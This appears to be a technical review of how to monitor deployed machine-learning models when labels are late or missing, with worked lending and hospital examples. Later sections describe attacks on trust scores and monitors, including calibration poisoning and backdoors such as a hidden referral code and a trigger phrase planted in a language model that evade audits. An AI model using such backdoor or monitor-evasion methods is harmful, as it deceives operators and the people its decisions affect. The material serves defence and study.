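$$\text{confidence} = \sigma(t), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \sigma(\kappa t), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

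where $\kappa$ is a single number that depends on the shift. If links between accounts of different classes become more common, the neighbours reveal less and $\kappa$ can fall below 1. With $\kappa = 0.5$, predictions with confidence 0.90 are right 75% of the time. A temperature of $1/\kappa = 2$ corrects this, and anyone who knew the model's new accuracy could work out $\kappa$.

Bahi estimated the model's accuracy without labels and used the estimate to correct its confidence. The correction halved the calibration gap on artificial shifts but was unreliable on five real networks. A single temperature chosen with the true labels worked on all five, so the problem was the accuracy estimate rather than the simple correction formula.

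### Changes in the inputs

Many operators monitor the data instead of estimating accuracy. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 studies and describe changes in the inputs and in the model's predictions as common proxies for performance when labels are missing. In finance, the most common measure of such changes is the *population stability index*. If $a_k$ is the old share of cases in group $k$ and $b_k$ the new share, then

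$$\text{PSI} = \sum_k (b_k - a_k)\ln\frac{b_k}{a_k}$$

According to Solozobov, financial firms typically treat an index value above 0.2 as a significant change, a rule with no theoretical basis or known error rate. Suppose a lender's model is right for 98% of salaried and 82% of self-employed applicants, and each group makes up half of the applications. If the salaried share rises to 75%, the index is 0.27, which is above the threshold, but the model's accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%.

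Solozobov tested a combination of such measures on about 590,000 card transactions, adding artificial shifts and hiding the fraud labels for 30 to 180 days. The combination detected every shift that changed the inputs, including those that also changed how the inputs related to fraud. It detected none of the pure concept shifts, which changed only that relation, and the earlier test on Lending Club loans had the same result for such shifts. Solozobov also proposed proxies based on disagreement between models and on business processes, but tested only three of the framework's seven kinds of proxy.

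Another option is to learn from past months which changes in the proxies coincided with a loss of accuracy. Solozobov describes PRODEM, a system that does this for card fraud and was built on private Mastercard data. It gives only monthly estimates, which Solozobov considers too slow for the decisions a fraud team makes daily or weekly.

### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

An operator would prefer an alarm that ignores harmless changes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a monitor for this called D3M. Like Rejectron, it looks for inputs on which models that fit the old data disagree. It works on batches:

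1. Train a network whose last layer gives a distribution of possible raw scores for each input. The average over this distribution gives the ordinary prediction, and random draws give alternative predictions.
2. Take many random batches of familiar inputs that were not in the training data. For each batch, draw many sets of alternative predictions and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the ordinary predictions.
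3. Calculate the same number for a batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it is higher than, for example, 90% of the recorded numbers.

Suppose each batch has 20 inputs, and in 90% of familiar batches the highest disagreement is at most 7 out of 20. A new batch whose highest disagreement is 9 out of 20 then triggers an alarm. About one batch in ten triggers an alarm even if nothing has changed, so a weekly check would give about five false alarms a year.

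The third step needs neither labels nor the original training data, which helps a hospital that may not keep patient records indefinitely. But the hospital has to train its network with the special last layer, so it can't add D3M to a finished random forest.

Nguyen and colleagues analyse an idealised two-class version that searches all well-fitting models for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. They assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, which excludes concept shift. They prove that the false-alarm rate stays near the chosen level if no well-fitting model disagrees with the deployed model more on the new inputs than on the old ones.

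But more disagreement doesn't necessarily mean more errors, since the deployed model may be the one that is right. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which the two are supposed to coincide. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's old error rate, and let $\kappa$ be a limit on how much the shift changes the probability of any set of inputs. The disagreement rate must then rise by at least

$$2(\kappa + \epsilon)$$

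No real shift can meet this condition. The inputs on which two fixed models disagree are a set of inputs, so their share can rise by at most $\kappa$. The evidence that D3M's alarms indicate harm therefore comes from its experiments.

The table shows how often D3M detected shifts known to reduce accuracy, with the false alarm rate set to 10%. Detectron is an older disagreement method that needs the training data and adjusts models during monitoring.

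| Shift | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Lymph node slides, other hospitals | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

D3M worked very well on the slides but not on the heart data, where its results also varied widely between training runs. With 50 inputs, the standard deviation was 33 percentage points. A hospital that trains the monitor once would need labelled examples of harmful shifts to find out whether its version worked well.

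The best evidence that D3M can separate shifts that lower a model's performance from shifts that don't comes from hospital data. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed in later years, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data. Performance fell, and D3M and the other methods all detected the shift. However, an alarm applies to a whole batch of patients, not to individual patients.

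### How late is too late?

Once labels start to arrive, the lender can measure errors directly, but only for older predictions. Lafrance and colleagues simulated this delay with their replica of the mental health survey, in which a weakening relation made the classifier less precise. They assumed 300 new people a day and weakened the relation in 20 steps of 500 people each. Their alarm goes off when precision has fallen by more than 5 percentage points.

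| Label delay | Day of first alarm | Predictions made during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| One week | 17 | about 2,000 |
| One month | 40 | about 9,000 |
| One year | 375 | about 109,500 |

The last two rows are extrapolations because the simulated decline lasted only about 33 days. Lafrance and colleagues report that the alarm never sounded with a delay of a month or a year, but no other result was possible in such a short simulation.

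The first alarm may also be partly due to chance. Each step contained roughly 270 positive predictions, so the measured precision has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Even with instant labels, the alarm stopped for the next three steps and then returned.

Whether a delay is acceptable depends on how fast the relation changes. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the delay $\Delta$ by the duration $W$ of the change:

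$$\rho = \frac{\Delta}{W}$$

It treats a ratio of 0.25 between the label delay and the duration of the change as safe. At a ratio of 1, the arriving labels come from a mixture of the old and new relations, and at 2, the new relation has completely replaced the old one before the label arrives. If a lender waits a year for labels, a change spread over four years has a ratio of 0.25, and one that takes six months has a ratio of 2. The lender can't know in advance how long a change will take, and no delay is safe if the change is sudden.

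A simulation can at least show which relation to check first. Lafrance and colleagues found that the classifier's precision fell below 70% once the link between "my condition interferes with my work" and seeking treatment had lost about 35% of its strength (95% interval 21% to 44%). Weakening the links of the next four most important inputs by up to half never pushed precision below 70%. The result changed little under other assumptions about which survey answers influence which. When the first new labels arrive, an operator could therefore begin with people who report that their condition interferes with their work.

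### Early signs instead of final outcomes

A *surrogate label* is an outcome that arrives early and is related to the true label. A lender can use a missed payment in the first three months as a surrogate for default. Suppose that among old loans, 40% of the borrowers who eventually defaulted had missed an early payment, compared with 5% of those who repaid. If $q$ is the share of new borrowers who miss an early payment, the estimated default rate is

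$$d = \frac{q - 0.05}{0.40 - 0.05}$$

If 8.5% of new borrowers miss one, the estimate is 10%.

This can also test a trust score early. Suppose the model predicted that all the new borrowers would repay. Of those with high trust scores, 6% miss an early payment, compared with 15% of those with low scores. The estimated default rates are 2.9% and 28.6%, so the score seems to rank the predictions well. The check on the gas turbines worked similarly, since sensor readings arrived almost immediately while emissions labels never did.

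However, the relation between the surrogate and the label can change. If the lender starts to send payment reminders, perhaps only 30% of eventual defaulters will miss an early payment. With a true default rate of 10%, the share of all borrowers who miss one falls to 7.5%, and the formula underestimates the default rate at 7.1%. The surrogate can also make the trust score look more accurate than it is. If both depend on income, for example, they may agree with each other more than either agrees with the final outcome.

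Prati and de Faria use calibrated probabilities as temporary labels. A loan with a 20% predicted chance of default counts as 0.2 of a default and 0.8 of a repayment until the true label replaces both numbers. The performance figures can then include recent cases, but any calibration error also affects those figures.

Prati and de Faria used a stream of flight records whose labels arrived 132 minutes late on average. The model's average confidence was 9.1 percentage points higher than its accuracy. When they filled in missing labels with the model's raw probabilities, their accuracy estimate was 9.0 points higher than the one based on labelled flights alone. After they recalibrated the probabilities on the labels that had arrived, the two estimates differed by 1.7 points. They did not compare either estimate with the true accuracy. Recalibration also lags behind a concept shift by the length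 of the delay, because it uses the latest available labels.

### What a small audit can establish

In some tasks, the truth already exists but is expensive to find. A pathologist can examine a slide today, and a clerk can compare a scanned form with the original. An operator can then have someone check a random sample of predictions. If the error rate is $e$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ random checks is $(1 - e)^n$. Setting this to 5% for 300 checks gives

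$$(1 - e)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx 0.01$$

If 300 random checks find no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 1%. In general, when $n$ random checks find no errors, this limit is about $3/n$. If the 300 checks find three errors, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

The audit sample has to come from the predictions that the operator wants to rely on. An audit of everything the model predicts doesn't bound the error rate among predictions with high trust scores. An audit of last month's predictions also can't guarantee the error rate for next month's, although it will detect a concept shift that has already happened if the shift is large enough.

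The operator can test the trust score as well as the model by dividing the checks between predictions with high, medium and low scores. The numbers below are invented.

| Trust score | Share of all predictions | Checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Medium | 20% | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Low | 10% | 100 | 25 | 25% |

The error rate rises as the score falls, so the score separates more reliable predictions from less reliable ones here. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of predictions gives a total error rate of $0.7 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 8\% + 0.1 \times 25\%$, or 4.8%. Dividing 34 errors by 300 checks would give 11.3%, which is too high because low-scoring predictions are overrepresented in the sample. Only 100 of the checks were on high-scoring predictions, so the true error rate for that group could still be as high as about 4.7%. An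 operator who needs that rate to be at most 1% should use most of the checks on that group.

A lender cannot audit repayment on new loans like this, because the truth doesn't exist yet.

### When only granted loans get labels

Labels for rejected loan applicants never arrive, so waiting for them doesn't help. Suppose a model rates 1,000 applicants. It predicts repayment for 800, who all get loans, and default for 200, who are all rejected. Of the 800, 40 default, and 100 of the 200 would have defaulted if they had received loans.

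The model identified 100 of the 140 defaulters, so its recall for default is 71%. But the lender sees only the 40 defaults that the model missed, so it measures a recall of zero. Measured accuracy is too high, at 95% among granted loans compared with 86% among all applications. The lender also learns nothing about its rejections, half of which were mistakes.

To correct this, the lender can grant loans to a random 10% of the rejected applicants. On average, 10 of those 20 will default. Counting them equally with the other loans gives a recall of 10/50, or 20%. The lender should instead divide each labelled case by the probability $\pi_i$ that it would get a label:

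$$\text{estimated recall} = \frac{\sum_{\text{labelled, caught}} 1/\pi_i}{\sum_{\text{labelled, defaulted}} 1/\pi_i} = \frac{10 \times 10}{10 \times 10 + 40} = 71\%$$

Each default among the audited rejections counts as ten, and each default among the granted loans counts as one. The estimate is noisy because the number of defaults among 20 random rejections often varies by two or more. The estimate would be 67% with 8 defaults and 75% with 12.

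The method fails if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose a loan officer picks the 20 most promising rejections instead of a random 20, and only 4 default. The same weights then give a recall of 50%. If some kinds of applicant never get a loan, no weight can make up for their missing labels.

Prati and de Faria simulated such a stream 200 times. Every approved case eventually got a label, but a rejected case got one only through a random audit. The table shows how far, on average, the estimated recall was from the true value.

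| Method | Which rejections get audited | Bias in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Count labelled cases only | Random ones | −0.434 |
| Weight by the true audit probability | Random ones | −0.030 |
| Fill in calibrated probabilities | Random ones | +0.013 |
| Weight by a wrong audit probability | Depends on the true label | +0.227 |
| Fill in calibrated probabilities | Depends on the true label | +0.031 |

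Weighting by the true audit probability removed nearly all the bias, but individual estimates had a typical error of 0.144. Filling in calibrated probabilities reduced this to 0.028. Those probabilities also depend on the audit, because only the audit provides labelled rejections for calibrating them.

Delay makes the correction harder if one outcome takes longer to confirm. In a version of the simulation with both audits and such delays, filling in probabilities still overestimated recall by 0.094. When the delays were the same but every case would eventually get a label, the estimate from the labelled cases alone was almost unbiased (−0.003), and the correction made it worse (+0.055). A lender should therefore find out why labels are missing before correcting for the missing labels.

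### Setting the threshold from costs

An operator who has checked the score still has to decide which predictions to send to a reviewer. Suppose a review costs 5 and an error that nobody catches costs 200. If a prediction has a chance $p$ of being wrong, relying on it costs $200p$ on average. Assuming that a reviewer always finds the right answer, a review is worth its price when

$$200p > 5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 2.5\%$$

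This rule requires a probability. Two predictions with Jiang trust scores of 3.0 and 2.0 could have error probabilities of 4% and 10%, in which case the operator should review both. With the same scores, the probabilities could instead be 0.5% and 2%, and the operator should review neither. A ranking is enough only if the number of reviews is fixed in advance. For example, a clinic with time for 50 reviews a day can review the 50 predictions with the lowest scores.

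To turn a score into a probability of error, the operator can group labelled predictions by score and use each group's error rate. Near a threshold of 2.5%, estimating that rate to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 3,700 labels. But small errors in the probability add little to the average cost near the threshold. Relying on a prediction with a 3% chance of error costs 6 on average, only 1 more than a review.

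Larger errors can arise when the mix of outcomes changes. Consider a model that correctly identifies 85% of defaulters and 85% of those who repay. If half of all applicants default, a prediction of default is right 85% of the time, but if only 5% do, it is right only 23% of the time. When Prati and de Faria simulated this change, the model's F1 score fell from 0.848 to 0.355, although its accuracy within each class remained about 85%. An operator who saw only the fall in F1 might retrain the model instead of adjusting its probabilities and threshold, even though it still separates the classes as well as before.

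### What reviewers do with a flag

The threshold also depends on the reviewer. Suppose she corrects only 60% of the errors she sees and turns 2% of right predictions into wrong ones. A review is then worth its price when

$$200 \times 0.60\,p - 200 \times 0.02\,(1 - p) > 5$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 7.3%. With a threshold of 2.5%, the operator would pay for many reviews that do more harm than good.

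The studies of label-free monitoring provide little evidence about these numbers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospital committees could review D3M's alarms, but they tested the monitor without any reviewers. They also warn that alarms based on small batches may tire the staff. Solozobov does not settle which actions should follow from the monitoring results. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and related controls for deployed models. Many propose a design or prototype, and fewer test it under realistic working conditions or over a long period.

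An operator can test how the trust score affects its reviewers by giving them cases whose answers it already knows. For loan officers, these would be loans that have already ended, with the outcomes removed. The operator could show the score for a random half of the cases and hide it for the other half, then compare how many errors the reviewers correct and how many right predictions they wrongly change. If officers correct fewer errors in high-scoring cases when the score is shown than when it is hidden, the score is making them less careful. Auditors should not see the score, because if they tend to approve high-scoring predictions, the score will look better than it is.

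## Can an attacker make a wrong prediction look trustworthy?

A detection rate is an average over the errors in a test set, and an attacker can use inputs from outside it. Suppose a lender's trust score flags 95% of the wrong repayment predictions among ordinary applicants. A fraud ring submits invented applications, each with an independent 5% chance of escaping the flag. After 14 attempts, the ring has probably found one that works. It can then submit near copies, and the lender will flag almost none of them, although the detection rate for ordinary applicants is still 95%.

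An attacker who knows the model and the monitor can do this search in private. *RODEO* (2025) reports a detector of unusual images with an AUROC of 0.931 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Under a strong attack the AUROC was 0.000, so the detector rated practically every unusual image as more normal than every normal one. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested DUQ, which compares an input's features with a learned centre for each class. DUQ rejected all unaltered house-number images but missed 28% of them after small changes.

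### Trust, distrust and corrupted records

An attacker's most obvious aim is to make a wrong prediction look trustworthy. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) calls this an overconfidence attack. The attacker can use an error the model already makes. If a model wrongly predicts with confidence 0.60 that a borrower will repay, raising the confidence to 0.95 is enough to get the loan past the lender's threshold. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes four attacks that change a model's confidence but not its predicted labels, so its measured accuracy stays the same.

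An attacker may instead want people to distrust correct predictions. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) warns that such an attack could overload a hospital with unnecessary analysis. Suppose a clinic can review 50 predictions a day and normally gets 50 flags. If an attacker causes 200 more, and the staff can't tell the false flags from the real ones, they will reach only a fifth of the cases that needed review.

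The attacker can also be the model's owner. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) imagine a lender that wants to turn away one group without openly rejecting anyone. The lender lowers the model's confidence for that group and sends its applicants to a long review, where many give up. The researchers prove that an owner can always alter a neural network so that its raw scores change for inputs in a chosen region and stay the same everywhere else. They also built a practical version of the attack that kept the predictions accurate, so an audit of accuracy wouldn't expose it.

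They propose auditing the model's calibration. If the model is correct on 95% of the group's cases but reports a confidence of 0.60, the gap is 35 percentage points. But if the group makes up only 4% of the audited cases, it adds at most 1.4 points to the overall calibration error, so the auditor's reference data must include enough cases from the affected group. A cryptographic proof shows the auditor that the confidences really come from the deployed model, without revealing its parameters. The audit still needs true labels, which will never exist for applicants who gave up during the review.

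A third aim is to corrupt the reference data the score depends on, such as the old loans that serve as neighbours or set a threshold. The attacker then doesn't have to disguise each new input, because the lender's own records make it look trustworthy.

### What the attacker has to control

An attacker who wants to stay inside a safety envelope must control enough inputs to preserve the relations between them. Someone who falsifies only the LandShark robot's GPS has to keep the GPS speed close to the wheel speed, but with control of both, they can change the two together. A loan applicant fills in most of the form herself, so she may be able to invent an income and a job history that fit each other.

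Small errors can also add up. Tiwari and colleagues' monitor missed an extra 0.1 metres per second on the wheel speed, which over an hour would put a position calculated from the wheels off by 360 metres. They suggest checking relations over longer periods to catch slow drift. Their own drifting attacks gave the same results as constant offsets, but they say they were probably "not clever" in designing them. The monitor can also learn new envelopes while the robot drives, but if someone is attacking at the time, it learns the false readings as normal.

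An attacker can raise a neighbour score by changing the input or the stored examples. For the Jiang trust score, suppose the nearest default is 0.5 away and the nearest repaid loan is 1.5 away, so a prediction of repayment scores 0.33. Planting a "repaid" loan at a distance of 0.1 raises the score to 5. Removing isolated examples helps against a single planted loan but not against a tight cluster of them, which looks denser than the real data. An attacker who can't change the records needs an input whose features resemble the wrong class. That is hard if the distance uses raw attributes that the lender verifies. It is easier if the distance uses a network's features, because small changes to an image can change those features a lot.

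A conformal guarantee covers new cases that are exchangeable with the old ones. A deliberately chosen input isn't, so an attacker who controls the input can defeat the guarantee. An attacker who can alter the calibration records can affect the intervals for everyone. In the airline example, the 90th smallest of 99 old forecast errors sets the width of the interval. If an attacker makes the nine largest errors look tiny, the threshold drops to what used to be the 81st smallest, and coverage falls from 90% to about 81%. If the attacker instead makes ten errors look enormous, the threshold becomes enormous too, and every interval is too wide to be useful.

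*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) limits this damage by calibrating several prediction sets on separate parts of the data. The final set includes a class only if a majority of these sets do. One altered record can affect only one part. If there are 11 sets and all of them would include the true class without an attack, the attacker has to corrupt at least six parts to remove it. But each part has fewer records than the full data, so its threshold is noisier.

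### One score for errors, unfamiliar inputs and attacks

A user doesn't know in advance whether an input is ordinary, unfamiliar or altered by an attacker. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, therefore tested one score with a single threshold on all three kinds of input. At each of 13 or 25 layers of a network, they compress the internal values, assign them to clusters, and use the training labels in those clusters to estimate the probability of each class. These probabilities form a map of how the evidence for each class develops through the network. The score is the similarity between this map and the typical map for the predicted class, built from training images that the network classified correctly and confidently.

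The threshold was set so that 95% of correct predictions on ordinary CIFAR-100 images passed. The table shows how many of the inputs that should have failed also passed.

| Input | Convolutional network, confidence | Convolutional network, multi-layer score | Transformer, confidence | Transformer, multi-layer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, misclassified | 65% | 63% | 57% | 55% |
| House numbers | 57% | 46% | 34% | 34% |
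| Scenes | 50% | 44% | 49% | 40% |
| Attack: BIM | 82% | 77% | 69% | 51% |
| Attack: PGD | 85% | 73% | 71% | 53% |
| Attack: CW | 30% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Attack: DeepFool | 19% | 36% | 30% | 23% |

The multi-layer score is the more consistent of the two, but between 23% and 77% of attacked images still pass. With the settings used here, CW and DeepFool leave the wrong class only slightly ahead, so plain confidence catches many of these images. BIM and PGD cause confident errors, and the internal layers help more against them. An older method, which checks whether the answer stays the same after the image is filtered, let through fewer attacked images for three of the four attacks on each network, but more of the ordinary errors.

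Capelli and colleagues argue that methods based on internal values are by design more robust to attacks, but their experiments don't establish this for an attacker who knows the multi-layer score. All four attacks try only to change the network's answer, and the paper reports none that also tries to keep the score high. The figures in the table are therefore better read as a lower limit on what such an attacker could get past the threshold.

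### Two models that pass the same tests

Testing a model thoroughly before deployment doesn't rule out a hidden flaw. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that a sound model and a compromised one can have exactly the same accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage, yet behave very differently in use.

The proof relies on an input $v$ that is zero in every case used for testing. If $s_f(x)$ is the sound model's raw score, the compromised model's is

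$$s_{f'}(x) = s_f(x) + W\,v(x)$$

For a lender, $v$ could be 1 if an applicant enters a certain referral code and 0 otherwise. No test application contains the code, so both models make identical predictions on all of them, and any measure calculated from those predictions and the true labels must be the same for both. For an applicant with a raw score of −2, the predicted chance of default is 88%. With $W = 8$, entering the code raises the score to 6, and the compromised model predicts repayment with 99.8% confidence. In an artificial example with this $W$, both models were 82.4% accurate in testing. Once the hidden input became active, the compromised model's accuracy fell to 40.9%.

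This part of the proof is sound, and it closely resembles the argument that no trust score can detect a pure concept shift. Shakhovska and colleagues also conclude that detecting the flaw requires examining the model's internals by measuring how strongly it responds to each input. That follows only because they define a prediction-based test as one limited to inputs from the test distribution. An auditor could instead enter the code and watch the prediction change, without seeing any weights. Knowing what to enter is difficult, because twenty unused yes-or-no fields have about a million combinations and a free-text field has far more.

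Looking inside the model isn't always enough either. In a linear model, the weight on the code is visible even if every application leaves the field blank. But a neural network can respond only to the exact code, so its sensitivity to that field on ordinary applications is zero. The proof avoids this problem by averaging the sensitivity over reference inputs that use every field. It also requires comparing the result with the profile of a model already known to be sound, which a buyer may not have.

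In the experiments, researchers trained a classifier to predict which Telegram messages readers would forward most, and planted a rare cue in a growing share of the heavily forwarded training messages. Adding the cue to a new message then made the classifier rate that message as popular.

| Share of the class with the cue | Accuracy | Coverage | Change in explanation | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
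| 0% | 73.3% | 89.9% | 0.098 | 28% |
| 15% | 75.2% | 89.4% | 0.105 | 66% |
| 35% | 78.5% | 89.6% | 0.120 | 77% |
| 80% | 89.3% | 89.9% | 0.177 | 88% |

Coverage stayed level and accuracy rose, because the validation messages also contained the cue, which made the task easier. The only warning sign was a change in the model's explanation profile, but even under the strongest attack it would have been too small to trigger the paper's alarm, which is set at 0.20. In the same paper, an unpoisoned model trained on 2,400 messages had a change of 0.18, about as large as the one the attack caused.

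For the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, planting a trigger phrase in 20% of one class raised attack success from 39% to 99%, while coverage on clean messages stayed between 88% and 90%. The explanation audit missed this trigger too, because none of its reference texts contained the phrase. Shakhovska and colleagues, who ran each setting only once, report this as a limit of their method.

The theorem doesn't cover a monitor that looks at inputs after deployment, as they also note. A safety envelope could easily catch the lender's referral code, because the field was blank in all the training data and any entry would break that pattern. But if the attacker had planted the code in the training data, an envelope learned from the same records would accept it.

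### Why late labels help the attacker

The errors caused by a successful attack eventually become visible. If a lender grants 500 loans a month and 2% of them use the hidden code and default, the lender makes 10 bad loans a month. If defaults take a year to appear, it will have made 120 bad loans before it sees the first default, and the attacker may have stopped by then. Fraud labels take 30 to 180 days, so at the same rate 10 to 60 errors would accumulate before the first label arrived.

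Early signs are less reliable against someone who knows about them. A fraudster can make the first three payments so the loan looks healthy. Random audits, where possible, can miss rare attacks. If one prediction in a thousand is an attack, 300 random checks will include no attacks about 74% of the time.

Label-free monitoring may also be misleading under attack. Shakhovska and colleagues track a model's average uncertainty on new inputs and find that it broadly rises with the error rate as Telegram messages and Reddit posts change over time. They study five time periods for each source, with no attacker. An attack that makes wrong predictions more confident would lower the average uncertainty, so the monitor would show an improvement.

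### Defences tested against informed attackers

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on inputs altered to fool it. In *RODEO*, this raised the CIFAR-10 detector's AUROC under attack from 0.000 to 0.702, but lowered it on unaltered images from 0.931 to 0.874. The protection varied widely between datasets. Even with adversarial training, attacks reduced the AUROC from 0.873 to 0.686 on head scans and from 0.615 to 0.149 on a dataset for detecting defects in industrial products.

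Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, note that earlier defences often resist only attacks on unfamiliar inputs, or do worse when nobody attacks. An attacker can also make familiar inputs look strange to cause distrust. Their method's average AUROC was about 7 points higher than the next best method's under attack and 3 points higher without an attack. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) instead scores several noisy copies of each input. It was tested against attackers who had full access to the network and adapted their attacks to out-of-distribution detection. Its performance remained strong with as few as five copies, though 25 gave the best balance between robustness and computing time.

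Making a classifier harder to fool doesn't necessarily make its confidence more useful. Suppose one model is right on 50 of 100 attacked images and another on 60. If the first is right on 45 of its 50 most confident answers and the second on only 38, a user who accepts half the answers gets an error rate of 10% with the first and 24% with the second. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) found that several well-known forms of adversarial training raised accuracy under attack but made confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The paper proposes training the model against changes that distort its uncertainty as well as its answer, and reports a better combination of accuracy and ranking than earlier methods. Its main comparison uses AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that try to cause wrong labels, so it tests the ranking less severely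 than an attack on the uncertainty would.

Proofs offer firmer protection, but only against the kinds of attack they cover. The guarantee for the majority vote over conformal sets holds as long as the number of altered records stays below a certain limit. Goldwasser and colleagues' Rejectron keeps its guarantee when an attacker chooses the new inputs, but loses it if the attacker can alter the old labels.
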